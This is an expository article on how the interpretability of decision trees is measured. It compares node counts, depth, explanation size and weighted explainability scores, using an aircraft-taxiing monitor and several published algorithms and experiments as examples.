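# Accuracy and explainability in decision trees: what size-based scores capture and what they miss

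## What is a decision tree, and why are small ones preferred?

A decision tree is a model that assigns a case to a class through a sequence of tests. For example, it might classify a patient as "high risk" or "low risk". The result of each test determines which test comes next, and the last result leads to a prediction. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the first algorithm for building decision trees to Morgan and Sonquist in 1963. Trees remain common for tabular data, meaning data that fit in a spreadsheet with one row per case and one column per attribute. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, say this is because people can inspect how a tree reaches each prediction.

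A decision tree can have five parts or five thousand, and people are unlikely to read one with thousands. Researchers who want readable trees therefore tend to look for small ones. They count a tree's parts and treat a low count as a sign that people will understand it.

### A tree for a taxiing aircraft

Boeing built an experimental system called TaxiNet that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a runway. From each image, a neural network estimates the plane's distance from the centreline and its heading angle, and a controller steers accordingly. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, ran it more than 4,000 times in a flight simulator under varying clouds, rain, times of day and starting positions. The plane settled within 1.5 metres of the centreline, as the test required, in only 55.2% of the runs,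 and it left the runway in 9.1%.

A system like that could use a monitor, a separate module that raises an alert when conditions make the camera's estimates unreliable. Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, adapted the case in this way. Their monitor takes in the type of cloud (one of six), the time of day and the plane's starting distance from the centreline, and it outputs "alert" or "no alert". One of the small trees they computed to describe the monitor looks like this:

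- Starting distance from the centreline?
  - under 0.5 m: **no alert**
  - 0.5 m to under 2.5 m: time of day?
    - 8 am to noon: **no alert**
    - any other time: **alert**
  - 2.5 m or more: **alert**

Each test is a *predicate*, and the point in the tree where it sits is an *internal node*. This tree has two predicates, starting distance and time of day. Every possible answer to a predicate leads down a *branch*, which ends either at another predicate or at a *leaf*, an end node that carries the predicted class. There are four leaves here. (Torfah and colleagues drew the structure as a decision diagram, in which several branches may run into the same node. In a tree each node has at most one incoming branch, so the two outcomes appear twice each.)

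Suppose a plane starts 1.2 metres from the centreline at 2 pm under an overcast sky. The top predicate tests distance, and 1.2 metres falls in the middle range, so the next predicate tests the time. Because 2 pm is outside the morning window, the tree outputs "alert". The overcast sky doesn't affect the result because this tree has no predicate for clouds. If the plane had started 0.3 metres from the centreline, one test would have been enough.

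The sequence of predicates and answers from the top to a leaf is a *path*. The depth of a leaf is the number of predicates on its path, and the *depth* of the tree is that of its deepest leaf, which is two here. Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, describe the general procedure recursively. If a tree D is a single leaf, D(x) is that leaf's class for every case x. Otherwise, D has a predicate f at the top and a smaller tree under each possible answer, and D(x) is the output of the smaller tree under the answer f(x).

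Since each path ends in one class, a reader can write it out as an if-then rule:

1. If the plane starts under 0.5 m from the centreline, then no alert.
2. If it starts 2.5 m or more from the centreline, then alert.
3. If it starts between 0.5 m and 2.5 m and the time is between 8 am and noon, then no alert.
4. If it starts between 0.5 m and 2.5 m and the time is outside those hours, then alert.

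A decision tree has one rule per leaf, and exactly one rule applies to any given case. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) contrast this with looser collections of rules, where several may apply to the same case and the model must take a vote among them.

People rarely write these trees by hand. The usual algorithm builds the tree from the top down using a set of examples. It picks the predicate that best separates the classes, splits the examples by their answers, and repeats this on each group.

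### Accuracy and fidelity

A decision tree may be the classifier itself. For example, a hospital could print one on a card for staff to follow, question by question, when choosing a treatment. A tree may also be a *surrogate tree*, which imitates another model so that people can see roughly how that model behaves. Researchers call the other model a *black box* because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret.

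The aircraft tree is a surrogate for the monitor, which is also a decision tree but has more than 800 nodes. An algorithm learned the monitor from 200 simulated runs. Torfah and colleagues treated it as a black box, feeding it inputs and recording the outputs.

The two uses call for different measures of success. *Accuracy* is the share of cases on which a model's output matches the truth. For the monitor, the truth is whether the plane strayed more than 2.5 metres from the centreline for more than ten computation steps. *Fidelity* is the share of cases on which a surrogate's output matches the black box's, whether or not the black box is right. Papers often call both "accuracy". For example, Torfah and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.90 for their two-predicate tree, but this is fidelity because they computed it against the monitor's outputs.

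High fidelity to a black box only loosely constrains a surrogate's accuracy. Suppose the black box is right on 90% of cases and the surrogate agrees with it on 90%. If every disagreement falls on a case the black box got right, the surrogate is right on only 80%. If there are two classes and every disagreement falls on a case the black box got wrong, the surrogate is right on 100%.

The two measures also differ in real data. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, built surrogate trees for a range of models, including a random forest (a model that pools the votes of many trees) for a prostate cancer data set of 97 cases. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed positives and false alarms. The surrogate reproduced the forest's predictions well, scoring 0.900 against them, although the forest itself scored only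 0.749 against the true labels.

Rudin and colleagues think surrogates are a bad idea for high-stakes decisions. They argue that a surrogate must be wrong about the black box somewhere, since otherwise the tree could replace it. When something looks wrong, the user then has trouble telling which model is at fault. Bastani and colleagues worry instead that replacing a complex model with a readable one often reduces accuracy, and they want people to be able to examine the model actually in use. A tree looks the same to its reader whether it is a surrogate or the model that makes the decisions, and the reasons for keeping it small are the same. But a surrogate can be clear and still mislead its reader about the black box, which can't be detected by measuring the tree's size.

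### Why small trees look easier to inspect

One reason to prefer a small tree is that a person can read all of it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) suggested that a model is transparent in the strictest sense, which he called *simulatability*, if a person can consider the whole model at once and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The aircraft tree meets this standard easily. The 800-node monitor does not, because a tree has more leaves than internal nodes (provided every predicate has at least two possible answers) and each leaf gives a rule, so the monitor has over 400 rules. Anyone can check one rule, but checking that none of them is strange takes a long time. Lipton concluded that trees are not interpretable by nature, and that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

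Often, though, the reader cares about a single case. An engineer who wants to know why one plane triggered an alert needs only one path, and path length grows much more slowly than tree size. If every predicate has two answers, a tree of depth 4 can have up to 16 leaves and a tree of depth 10 up to 1,024, but the deeper tree still classifies any case in at most ten tests. Park and colleagues limit depth to about four and accept extra leaves in return, because staff may have to review decisions by hand, for instance in clinical risk assessment. A "small" tree can therefore mean one with few leaves or one with short paths, depending on what the reader needs.

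Another reason to prefer small trees is that human memory is limited. Rudin and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, but I would not rely on that number.

 

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) points out that an item can be a whole chunk of knowledge. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember until one recognises three American agencies in them. What counts as one item depends on what the reader knows, so Miller's seven cannot be converted into a number of nodes. A reader with the tree on paper also doesn't need to memorise it. Rudin and colleagues make stronger, more practical arguments for small models. Some practitioners in healthcare and criminal justice do have to memorise the model, and short models need fewer inputs, which reduces the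 opportunities for typing errors. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, could require over 130 variables, and mistakes in entering them affected its outputs.

Finally, an expert can check each leaf against what is known about the subject. Rule 4 of the aircraft tree gives an alert before 8 am and after noon, and Fremont and colleagues found causes that would explain it. Early in the morning the light is dim. After noon the plane's own shadow moves into the camera's view and throws off the network; when they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon performance went away. An engineer who knows this can see why the rule is there and also what is wrong with it. Clouds make the shadow faint, and at 2 pm the system did better under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, while at 8 am it did much worse. The tree has no predicate for clouds,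 so it probably gives needless alerts on dark afternoons and misses some trouble on dark mornings. Somebody is likely to notice this because there are only four rules to check.

Bastani and colleagues had a physician do this kind of check on a surrogate tree for a forest that predicted diabetes risk. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree assigned low risk to those with any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. The physician knew of no link between these conditions and diabetes, and suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have taken steps to lower their risk. The data were consistent with this explanation, since patients in this group with no previous visit had a higher risk than those with one. Anyone who relied on the forest's prediction alone might have withdrawn preventive care from people who needed it. The surrogate tree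 had 31 nodes, so a tree can be larger than the aircraft one and still be useful to check.

### Overfitting is a separate matter

Statisticians also prefer small trees because large ones can *overfit*. A tree with enough leaves can reproduce chance patterns in the examples it was built from, and it then does worse on new cases. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists poor generalisation among the most significant limitations of trees, though it adds that larger trees are usually more accurate than sparse ones, especially on complex tasks.

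Torfah and colleagues calculate how many samples are enough to guard against the problem. If the search chooses among N different trees (or diagrams), and one of them matches the black box exactly, then log(N/δ)/ε samples ensure that the chosen tree's error rate is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The aircraft example needed 333 samples with δ and ε both at 0.05, and 555 when ε was lowered to 0.03. Allowing more nodes increases N, so bigger trees need more samples.

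That formula doesn't take the reader into account, so N stays the same if "time of day" is replaced with a sensor code that nobody can decipher. Overfitting can also be reduced without shrinking the tree. Bastani and colleagues had only 404 patients to train on, so their algorithm generated 1,000 artificial patients for each split it had to choose and had the forest label them. The extra samples greatly reduced overfitting in the larger trees but didn't make them quicker to read. Anyone building a surrogate can usually get more labels this way, which weakens the statistical case for a small tree but not the case based on readability. Likewise, a pruned tree's better predictions on new data don't make it easier to understand.

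### A stand-in for understanding

A *size-based score* is any measure of explainability that a program computes from the tree alone by counting its parts, with or without weights. Joshi and colleagues justify theirs by the human intuition that smaller trees are easier to explain. *Literati* (2026) likewise ties a tree's interpretability to its depth and number of leaves. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call such a measure a proxy because it is used instead of a test with people. Proxies save time and money, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or penalty being used.

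Without that validation, a proxy can overrate or underrate a tree's interpretability. The tree with the indecipherable sensor code has the same count as the original but is useless to its reader. A larger model may also suit people better than the smallest one available. Rudin and colleagues, who strongly advocate sparse trees, warn that more sparsity does not always mean more interpretability. They give the example of a loan decision that combines several small models, such as one for length of credit and another for history of default.

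The risk grows when a program optimises the score, because the search then favours any change that lowers the count, whether or not it helps people understand the tree. Any size-based score therefore needs to be tested with people, to see whether they answer questions about the higher-ranked tree more correctly or more quickly.

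## How is the size of a tree measured?

The aircraft tree has two internal nodes, four leaves and a depth of two. Researchers use all three numbers as measures of size, along with several averages. The choice matters because two measures can rank the same pair of trees in opposite orders.

### What each measure counts

A tree has I internal nodes and L leaves. Each leaf ℓ has depth d(ℓ), receives a share p(ℓ) of the cases, and has e(ℓ) different attributes on its path.

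| Measure | Formula | Aircraft tree |
|---|---|---|
| Internal nodes | I | 2 |
| Leaves | L | 4 |
| Depth | largest d(ℓ) | 2 |
| Average leaf depth | Σ d(ℓ) / L | 1.5 |
| Expected depth | Σ p(ℓ) · d(ℓ) | 1 to 2 |
| Largest explanation size | largest e(ℓ) | 2 |
| Expected explanation size | Σ p(ℓ) · e(ℓ) | 1 to 2 |

The numbers of internal nodes (I) and leaves (L) describe the whole tree. They matter to someone who has to approve every rule, since each leaf corresponds to one rule. If every predicate has two answers, the two counts are interchangeable, because each new predicate replaces one leaf with two, so L = I + 1. *Branches* (2024) points out that penalising leaves in this case favours the same trees as penalising predicates. When predicates have more than two answers, L = I + 1 no longer holds, because a predicate with b branches adds b − 1 leaves.

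Expected depth is the number of predicates a reader goes through, on average, to follow one prediction. Another way to compute it is to add up the share of cases that reach each internal node. In the aircraft tree, every plane reaches the distance predicate, but only planes that start between 0.5 and 2.5 metres from the centreline reach the time predicate, so the expected depth is 1 plus the share of planes in that range.

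Average leaf depth gives every rule the same weight, however few cases it applies to. Multiplying it by L gives the total number of conditions in all the rules, which is six for the aircraft tree.

A tree's depth is the largest number of tests a single prediction can require. It also limits the size of the whole tree, since a binary tree of depth d has at most 2^d − 1 internal nodes. Guidotti and colleagues use depth both as a measure of a tree's global complexity and as an upper bound on the local complexity of a single prediction. In some other readable models, global and local complexity are the same. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) points out that a generalised additive model adds up one curve per attribute, so a reader needs all the curves to explain even one prediction.

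### Where the measures disagree

Two binary trees can each have eight leaves but differ in shape. One might be balanced, with three predicates on every path. The other might be a chain, in which each predicate except the last sends some cases straight to a leaf and the rest to the next predicate. The chain's leaves have depths 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7.

| | Balanced tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Internal nodes | 7 | 7 |
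| Leaves | 8 | 8 |
| Depth | 3 | 7 |
| Average leaf depth | 3 | 4.375 |
| Expected depth if 90% of cases leave the chain at its first leaf | 3 | 1.39 |

The two trees have the same number of nodes, and the balanced tree has the lower depth and average leaf depth. In the last row, however, the chain has the lower expected depth. If 90% of cases leave the chain after one predicate and the rest spread evenly over the other seven leaves, its expected depth is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 34/7, or about 1.39. With the remaining cases still spread evenly, the chain has the lower expected depth whenever more than about 48% of cases leave at the first leaf. A hospital that uses the tree on thousands of routine patients might therefore prefer the chain, but an auditor who has to write out all the rules would need 35 conditions for the chain and only 24 for the balanced tree.

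Park and colleagues found a similar reversal in trees trained on real data. They compared their own method, which allows up to four branches at a node, with CART, a standard version of the top-down algorithm, and limited both to a depth of four. Over 21 data sets, their trees had more leaves than CART's on average (20.6 against 10.3) but shorter paths (2.95 predicates against 3.42). On one large data set, MagicTelescope, they had 77 leaves to CART's 14.8 and still had shorter paths. The extra branches account for much of the difference between the methods. When Park and colleagues restricted their method to two branches per node, it produced 9.5 leaves with paths of 3.22 predicates, while four branches gave 23.3 leaves with paths of 3.09. They add that neither leaf count nor path length is enough to establish that people can understand a tree.

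The conflict between depth and number of nodes predates the interest in explanation. Engineers also use trees and related structures to compute functions in hardware and software, where expected depth corresponds to running time and the number of nodes to the number of components. Chikalov (2011), in *Representing Boolean Functions by Decision Trees*, notes that often no single design minimizes both.

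Sometimes a single tree is the smallest by more than one measure. In *Totally Optimal Decision Trees for Monotone Boolean Functions*, Chikalov, Hussain and Moshkov found a tree with both the smallest possible depth and the fewest possible nodes for every function of up to five yes-or-no inputs in which changing an input from no to yes never changes the output from yes to no. Park and colleagues' comparison also included SPLIT, a tree-search program whose trees had fewer leaves (6.1) and a shorter path length (2.54) than both CART's trees and the multi-branch trees. However, SPLIT had the lowest balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class), at 0.790, compared with 0.822 for CART and 0.832 for the multi-branch trees.

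### Counting attributes instead of predicates

A path may test the same attribute several times. Suppose a patient's path runs through "age over 20?" (yes), "age over 40?" (yes) and "age over 60?" (no). The path has three predicates, but they simplify to a condition on one attribute, "aged over 40 and at most 60". The first predicate is redundant because anyone over 40 is also over 20.

*Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, 2022) defines the *explanation size* of a leaf as the number of distinct attributes on its path, so the leaf in the age example has depth 3 and explanation size 1. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves that a path can test attributes that are not logically needed for the prediction, and explanation size still counts these. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) had already used the term "explanation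 size" for a different measure, defined on lists of if-then rules tried in order. It counts the conditions in the rule that applied and in all the rules before it, because a full explanation has to show why the earlier rules did not apply. For a tree, this measure would count all three age predicates.

Souza and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drive-diagnosis data set called Sensorless. They built one tree with CART and another with their own algorithm. The trees have similar accuracy and the same size, so counting nodes or leaves would not distinguish them. Souza and colleagues then compared one leaf from each tree, choosing leaves that predict the same class and cover about 11,500 training examples each. The rule for CART's leaf requires the attribute D11 to be between −0.11 and 0.07, D9 to be above −0.01, and D10 to be at most 0.03. The rule for the other leaf only requires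 D11 to be between −0.01 and 0.03.

Explanation size is also less sensitive to how the predicates are written. If every predicate in the aircraft tree had to be a yes-or-no question about one threshold, the distance predicate would be split into "under 0.5 metres?" and "under 2.5 metres?", and the time predicate into "before 8 am?" and "before noon?". The new tree would have four internal nodes, five leaves and a depth of four, twice the original depth. It would still give the same output for every plane, and its largest explanation size would still be two.

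### Can a tree have both short paths and few attributes?

A *multiway* predicate has one branch for each value of an attribute, so testing that attribute again further down the path adds no information. In a multiway tree without such repeated tests, depth equals explanation size.

Souza and colleagues use this to show that the smallest explanation size any binary tree can achieve equals the depth of the shallowest multiway tree. To convert a multiway tree into a binary one, they replace each multiway predicate with a group of threshold predicates on the same attribute. The paths get longer but involve no new attributes. For the reverse conversion, they replace each threshold predicate with a multiway one on the same attribute and delete the repeats, which leaves at most one predicate per attribute on each path. The argument assumes that a tree classifies all n training cases correctly.

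A careless conversion from multiway to binary could produce very long paths if an attribute has hundreds of values. The remedy is to put the branches that most cases take near the top of each group of thresholds. If a predicate receives m cases and k of them take a certain branch, it is possible to place that branch at a depth of log(m/k), rounded up, plus one (logarithms here are to base 2). A branch that takes half the cases then has depth 2, and one that takes a thousandth of them has depth 11. Along any path the logarithms add up to at most log n, and the rounding and the extra one contribute at most 2 per multiway predicate. So there is always a binary tree with the smallest possible explanation size and a depth of at most

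2 × (smallest possible depth) + log n.

The same holds for the expected versions of both measures. The guarantee is loose in practice. With 1,024 cases and a smallest possible depth of 8, it only limits the depth to 26.

Souza and colleagues prove that, in general, no construction can achieve the minimum on both depth and explanation size. In their counterexample, every case has a serial number, and the classes alternate along it. A tree that tests only the serial number has an explanation size of one, but neighbouring cases always differ in class, so each of the n cases needs its own leaf and the depth is at least log n. The data also contain yes-or-no attributes, each of which picks out a scattered group of cases from one or more classes. These allow a much shallower tree, but each one adds a new attribute to the path. With c classes, and for any α within a certain range, they construct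 data on which every tree has either a depth more than α/2 times the minimum or an explanation size more than log(n/c)/(4α) times the minimum, so requiring a shallower tree increases the number of attributes.

The serial number also reveals a weakness in the measure. A tree that splits cases by serial number has the best possible explanation size, but nobody could learn from its rules why a case belongs to its class.

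### SER-DT

The proof that good trees exist relies on the shallowest multiway tree, which is too hard to find in general. Souza and colleagues therefore designed a faster algorithm, SER-DT (for "short explainable rules"). It measures the work remaining in a group of cases by counting the pairs whose classes differ, then multiplying that count by the group's total weight. If all cases matter equally, the weight is just the group's share of the data. SER-DT proceeds as follows:

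1. If all cases in the group have the same class, make a leaf.
2. Otherwise, look for predicates that leave each of the two resulting groups with at most half the remaining work. If there are any, use one of them and repeat the procedure on both groups.
3. If there are none, consider for each attribute the single value whose cases hold the most remaining work, and choose the attribute for which that amount is smallest. Go up through its values until the cases at or below the current value hold at least half the work. Use two predicates to separate the cases below that value, at it and above it, and repeat the procedure on all three groups.

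Step 2 halves the work each time, so it can occur only a logarithmic number of times on any path. Step 3 uses two predicates but only one attribute. The resulting tree's depth and explanation size, both largest and expected, are within a factor proportional to log n of the smallest possible values. No polynomial-time algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

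Step 2 often leaves several predicates, so Souza and colleagues can take accuracy into account when choosing among them. CART picks the predicate that leaves the lowest *Gini impurity*, the chance that two examples drawn at random from the same group differ in class. SER-DT does the same among the predicates allowed in step 2, but first multiplies the impurity by a discount if the predicate's attribute is already on the path. With a discount of 0.97, SER-DT picks an attribute already on the path even if its impurity is up to about 3% higher than that of the best new one.

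They tested the algorithm on 20 data sets with ten random splits each, training on 70% of the examples and limiting both methods to a depth of six. The averages were:

| Method | Test accuracy | Expected explanation size |
|---|---|---|
| CART | 82.2% | 3.97 |
| SER-DT, discount 0.99 | 83.0% | 3.33 |
| SER-DT, discount 0.97 | 82.3% | 2.93 |
| SER-DT, discount 0.95 | 81.8% | 2.70 |
| SER-DT, discount 0.90 | 81.1% | 2.45 |

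At 0.97, the setting Souza and colleagues used for the main comparison, SER-DT's rules needed about one attribute fewer than CART's. The clearest success was a data set on credit card defaults, where the expected explanation size fell from 4.29 to 1.45 and accuracy stayed at 82%. The near-tie in average accuracy depends on one data set, Sensorless, where SER-DT scored 87.4% and CART 80.1%. Over the other 19 data sets, CART was ahead by about 0.3 percentage points, with leads of three points on letter recognition and about two on poker hands. Souza and colleagues also chose 0.97 after looking at accuracy on the test data, which can make a method look better than it is, although the more cautious setting of 0.99 was even more accurate.

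The poker-hand results also show that using fewer attributes need not shorten the paths. SER-DT cut the expected explanation size from 4.30 to 1.80, but the expected depth rose from 4.30 to 4.61. This helps someone who receives the finished rule but makes slightly more work for someone who follows the tree by hand. Across all 20 data sets the expected depth fell from 4.70 to 4.31, a much smaller drop than the one in explanation size. However, the depth limit of six had kept CART's trees shallow. Without it, CART's trees grew to an average depth of 19.3 and SER-DT's to 13.6, with expected explanation sizes of 6.68 and 4.49.

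A good theoretical guarantee did not make up for the lack of these practical choices. Souza and colleagues also ran EC2, an older algorithm whose guarantee on expected depth is as good as any fast algorithm can offer. Its trees had an expected depth of 4.62, higher than SER-DT's, and an accuracy of only 76.6%.

### Later use of the measure

Souza and colleagues returned to the theory in a 2025 journal version of the paper, and others have since adopted the count for different purposes. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) starts from a large collection of trees and selects a set of rules whose total size stays within a limit. Each rule's size can be counted as one, as its depth, or as the number of distinct attributes on its path. In a test on 500 trees of depth five, counting attributes produced models that used fewer attributes overall than counting each rule as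 one, whatever the limit.

*Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) argues in general for measuring single decisions, because a person subject to a decision doesn't care about variables that played no part in it. The paper's measure applies to other kinds of models as well as trees, and works by moving a case's values towards those of a reference case.

Reporting several measures of size together is a simple way to show where they disagree. *ConceptTree* (2026), on decision trees for robots that handle objects, reports the number of concepts used in test decisions, the number of internal nodes and the average path length. Park and colleagues reported leaves and path length but not explanation size, and they recommend that future work add counts of distinct attributes and a measure of how complicated the thresholds are.

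### Trees and decision diagrams

A tree can also be large because it has to repeat the same subtrees. For example, suppose a light has ten switches and is on whenever an odd number of them are on. The last switch tested can always change the result, so a tree has to test all ten on every path, which takes 1,023 internal nodes and 1,024 leaves. Most of these are copies, because after any number of switches, the result depends only on the remaining switches and whether the count so far is odd or even.

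A decision diagram avoids the copies because its branches can share a node. For the light, it needs one node for the first switch, two for each of the other nine (one for "odd so far" and one for "even so far") and two end nodes. That makes 19 internal nodes instead of 1,023. Florio, Martins and colleagues (2022) explain in *Optimal Decision Diagrams for Classification* that a diagram's width need not grow exponentially with its depth, and they credit an earlier researcher, Oliver, with the point that diagrams suit either-or patterns like this one.

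The copies also make learning harder, because an algorithm has to learn the same pattern several times, each time from only some of the training examples. Researchers call this *fragmentation*. One remedy is to grow a tree and merge its matching parts afterwards. *Optimizing Binary Decision Diagrams with MaxSAT for classification* (2022) describes a method in which two subtrees match if they test the same attribute at the top and their corresponding branches also match. A part of the tree with no clear prediction of its own is marked "unknown" and can match anything. *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* warns that merging may come too late, because fragmentation may already have led to poor predicates higher in the tree. Florio and colleagues instead optimise the predicates and the connections together. They found that this took about as much computation as searching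 for an optimal tree and gave smaller, more accurate models.

A diagram's node count is not directly comparable with a tree's. Merging two identical subtrees removes nodes but does not shorten any path or remove an attribute from it, so depth and explanation size stay the same. The diagram for the light still has 1,024 paths, each with ten predicates. The aircraft example has four nodes as a diagram and six as a tree, but an engineer checking every rule has four to check either way.

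## How can a score take account of the predicates a tree uses?

A plain count of nodes treats all predicates alike, although some are easier to answer than others. In the aircraft example, a watch is enough to tell whether it is morning, but identifying which of six cloud types is in the sky takes more care. Torfah and colleagues therefore let the user favour some predicates over others and combine these preferences with the size of the tree in a single number, the *explainability score*.

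### The explainability score

The user sets a node budget, which is the largest number of internal nodes a tree may have. The score adds a reward for every node in the budget that the tree leaves unused, and a smaller reward, which depends on the node's predicate, for every node it uses. Torfah and colleagues rescale the total to between 0 and 1. In the aircraft example, a diagram that tests only the time of day scored 0.95, and the one that tests starting distance and time scored 0.89. A diagram with five predicates (one for clouds, two for time and two for distance) scored 0.71.

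Joshi and colleagues give a version without the rescaling:

E = (B − m)(W + 1) + Σ w

Here B is the node budget and m is the number of internal nodes in the tree. Each predicate has a weight w, a positive whole number that the user picks, with higher weights for more desirable predicates. The sum includes the weight at each of the m internal nodes, so a predicate that appears twice counts twice. W is the highest weight of any available predicate, whether or not the tree uses it.

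For the aircraft, Joshi and colleagues set the weights at 1 for clouds, 3 for position (the starting distance from the centreline) and 4 for time. W is therefore 4, and each unused node adds 5 to the score. With a budget of five nodes, a tree that uses position once and time once leaves three nodes unused and scores 3 × 5 + 3 + 4 = 22.

The "+ 1" gives an unused node a higher value than even the user's favourite predicate. Without it, adding another time predicate would not lower the score, so a search for high scores could return trees with unnecessary time predicates.

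### A node count with prices

The formula is easier to interpret after some rearranging. A tree with no predicates would score B(W + 1). Each internal node gives up a reward of W + 1 and brings in w instead, so it lowers the score by W + 1 − w. Therefore

E = B(W + 1) − Σ (W + 1 − w)

where the sum again runs over the internal nodes. In other words, the score is a fixed number minus a weighted count of nodes. For the aircraft, a time predicate costs 1, a position predicate costs 2 and a clouds predicate costs 4. The table gives some examples with a budget of five.

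| Predicates in the tree | Internal nodes | Leaves | Total cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 3 | 1 | 24 |
| Position | 1 | 4 | 2 | 23 |
| Position, time | 2 | 6 | 3 | 22 |
| Clouds | 1 | 6 | 4 | 21 |
| Position, with time under three of its branches | 4 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

The leaf counts are higher than in the drawing of the aircraft tree because the drawing merged neighbouring branches with the same outcome, while the counts include every branch separately. The time predicate has three branches (8 am to noon, noon to 6 pm, and the rest of the day), and the position predicate has four, since it separates 2.5 to 3.5 metres from anything farther out.

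B appears only in the first term, so changing the budget changes every tree's score by the same amount without changing their ranking. A larger budget does allow larger trees into the comparison. With a budget of seven, the tree with position and time scores 32 instead of 22, although its total cost is still 3. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the budget, so comparing costs is safer.

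Adding 100 to every weight leaves the costs unchanged, because W also rises by 100. But doubling the weights to 2, 6 and 8 changes the costs to 7 for clouds, 3 for position and 1 for time. The last two trees in the table then swap places, since the clouds tree costs 7 and the four-node tree costs 6. Two users with the same tastes could therefore get different trees because one rated the predicates out of five and the other out of ten.

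### Does size come first?

A larger tree with favoured predicates can score higher than a smaller tree with disliked ones. With the aircraft weights, the tree with one clouds predicate scores 21, and the larger tree with position and time scores 22. Joshi and colleagues describe the score as putting size first and using the weights to choose among trees of the same size, which is true if all the weights are equal but not for the aircraft weights. The "+ 1" guarantees only that removing a node without changing the others raises the score.

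To give size strict priority, the score would have to give a larger reward for each unused node. A reward of BW is enough for any budget of two or more. The predicates of a tree with at most B nodes add at most BW in total, while a smaller tree gets at least BW for its extra unused nodes, plus something for its own predicates. For the aircraft, BW is 20, so the clouds tree would score 4 × 20 + 1 = 81 and the tree with position and time would score 3 × 20 + 3 + 4 = 67.

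Giving size strict priority is not obviously better. A tree with a single incomprehensible predicate would then score better than any tree with two clear ones, and the weights would only break ties. The formula that Joshi and colleagues use allows a trade between size and clarity, which is probably closer to what a reader wants. But the user should know how much clarity counts against size. With these weights, one clouds predicate counts as much as four time predicates, which is hard to guess from the numbers 1, 3 and 4.

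### The weights used in the experiments

Each aircraft weight equals seven minus the predicate's number of branches, which is six for clouds, four for position and three for time. The weights therefore probably don't come from asking people which predicates they understand. The formula fits with the earlier experiments of Torfah and colleagues, who chose to favour predicates with fewer branches.

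These weights have the odd consequence that, if two aircraft trees have the same number of leaves, the one with more internal nodes gets the higher score. A predicate with b branches has weight 7 − b, so its cost is 5 − (7 − b), or b − 2, and it adds b − 1 leaves to the tree. Over all m internal nodes, the total cost is L − 1 − m, where L is the number of leaves, which falls as m grows if L stays the same. For example, the clouds tree and the tree with position and time both have six leaves, so the higher-scoring tree has just as many rules as the other, and some of them are longer.

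In the other 18 benchmarks that Joshi and colleagues used, every predicate has the same weight. In Balance Scale, Car Evaluation and Yeast, three standard data sets from a public repository, that weight is 3. An unused node is then worth 4 and each used node lowers the score by 1, so with a budget of five nodes the score is 20 − m, where m is the number of used nodes. The score therefore depends only on how many nodes the tree uses, not on how many branches they have. In Car Evaluation, a predicate with four branches lowers the score by the same amount as one with three. One of the randomly generated benchmarks has predicates with two to six branches, all with a weight of 2.

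A user can give predicates different weights even when they are based on the same attribute. Torfah and colleagues used a benchmark on whether a program can prove a mathematical formula, in which the average length of the formula's clauses could be split into two, three or four ranges. Each split was a separate predicate, so a user could give the two-way split a higher weight than the four-way one. Predicates that combine several conditions could also have their own weights.

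### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses only the number of times each predicate appears, so their arrangement doesn't affect the score. With equal weights, the balanced tree and the chain compared earlier get the same score, even though most cases may have a much shorter path through the chain.

The score also doesn't depend on how many cases reach a predicate. A clouds predicate counts for 4 whether it is at the top of the tree, where somebody has to classify the sky for every plane, or on a branch that one plane in a hundred reaches.

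Repeated predicates are a more debatable case. The score for the last tree in the table counts the time predicate three times, which makes sense if the weights represent the effort of reading the whole tree. If they represent the effort of learning what each predicate means, the score should count it only once. With equal weights, a tree that tests one attribute in three places scores no better than a tree that tests three different attributes.

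As a result, quite different trees can share a score. Joshi and colleagues show two aircraft trees that each score 14, which means a total cost of 11. Two clouds predicates, one position predicate and one time predicate add up to that total, and so do one clouds, three position and one time. The first combination has four internal nodes and the second has five.

### Charging for predicates along a path

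Researchers in medical diagnosis and engineering have a similar problem, because some of their tests are expensive. In *Cost-Sensitive Classification*, Turney calculates the average cost of using a tree from the paths that cases take through it. For each case, he adds up the prices of the tests on its path, charging only once for a repeated test, and adds a penalty if the prediction is wrong. He then takes the average over all cases.

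If every test has a price of 1 and there is no penalty, this average is the expected explanation size. Without the penalty, Turney's measure is therefore a weighted version of the expected explanation size, just as the explainability score is a weighted version of the node count. With the aircraft costs as prices, a clouds predicate at the top of the tree would add 4 to the average, but one on a branch that one plane in a hundred reaches would add only 0.04.

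Tests with delayed results are an exception. If a laboratory needs a day to analyse blood, the doctor can't wait for one result before ordering the next test, and has to order every test that might be needed further down the tree. Turney therefore includes the cost of every test in the subtree, even those on branches the patient never takes.

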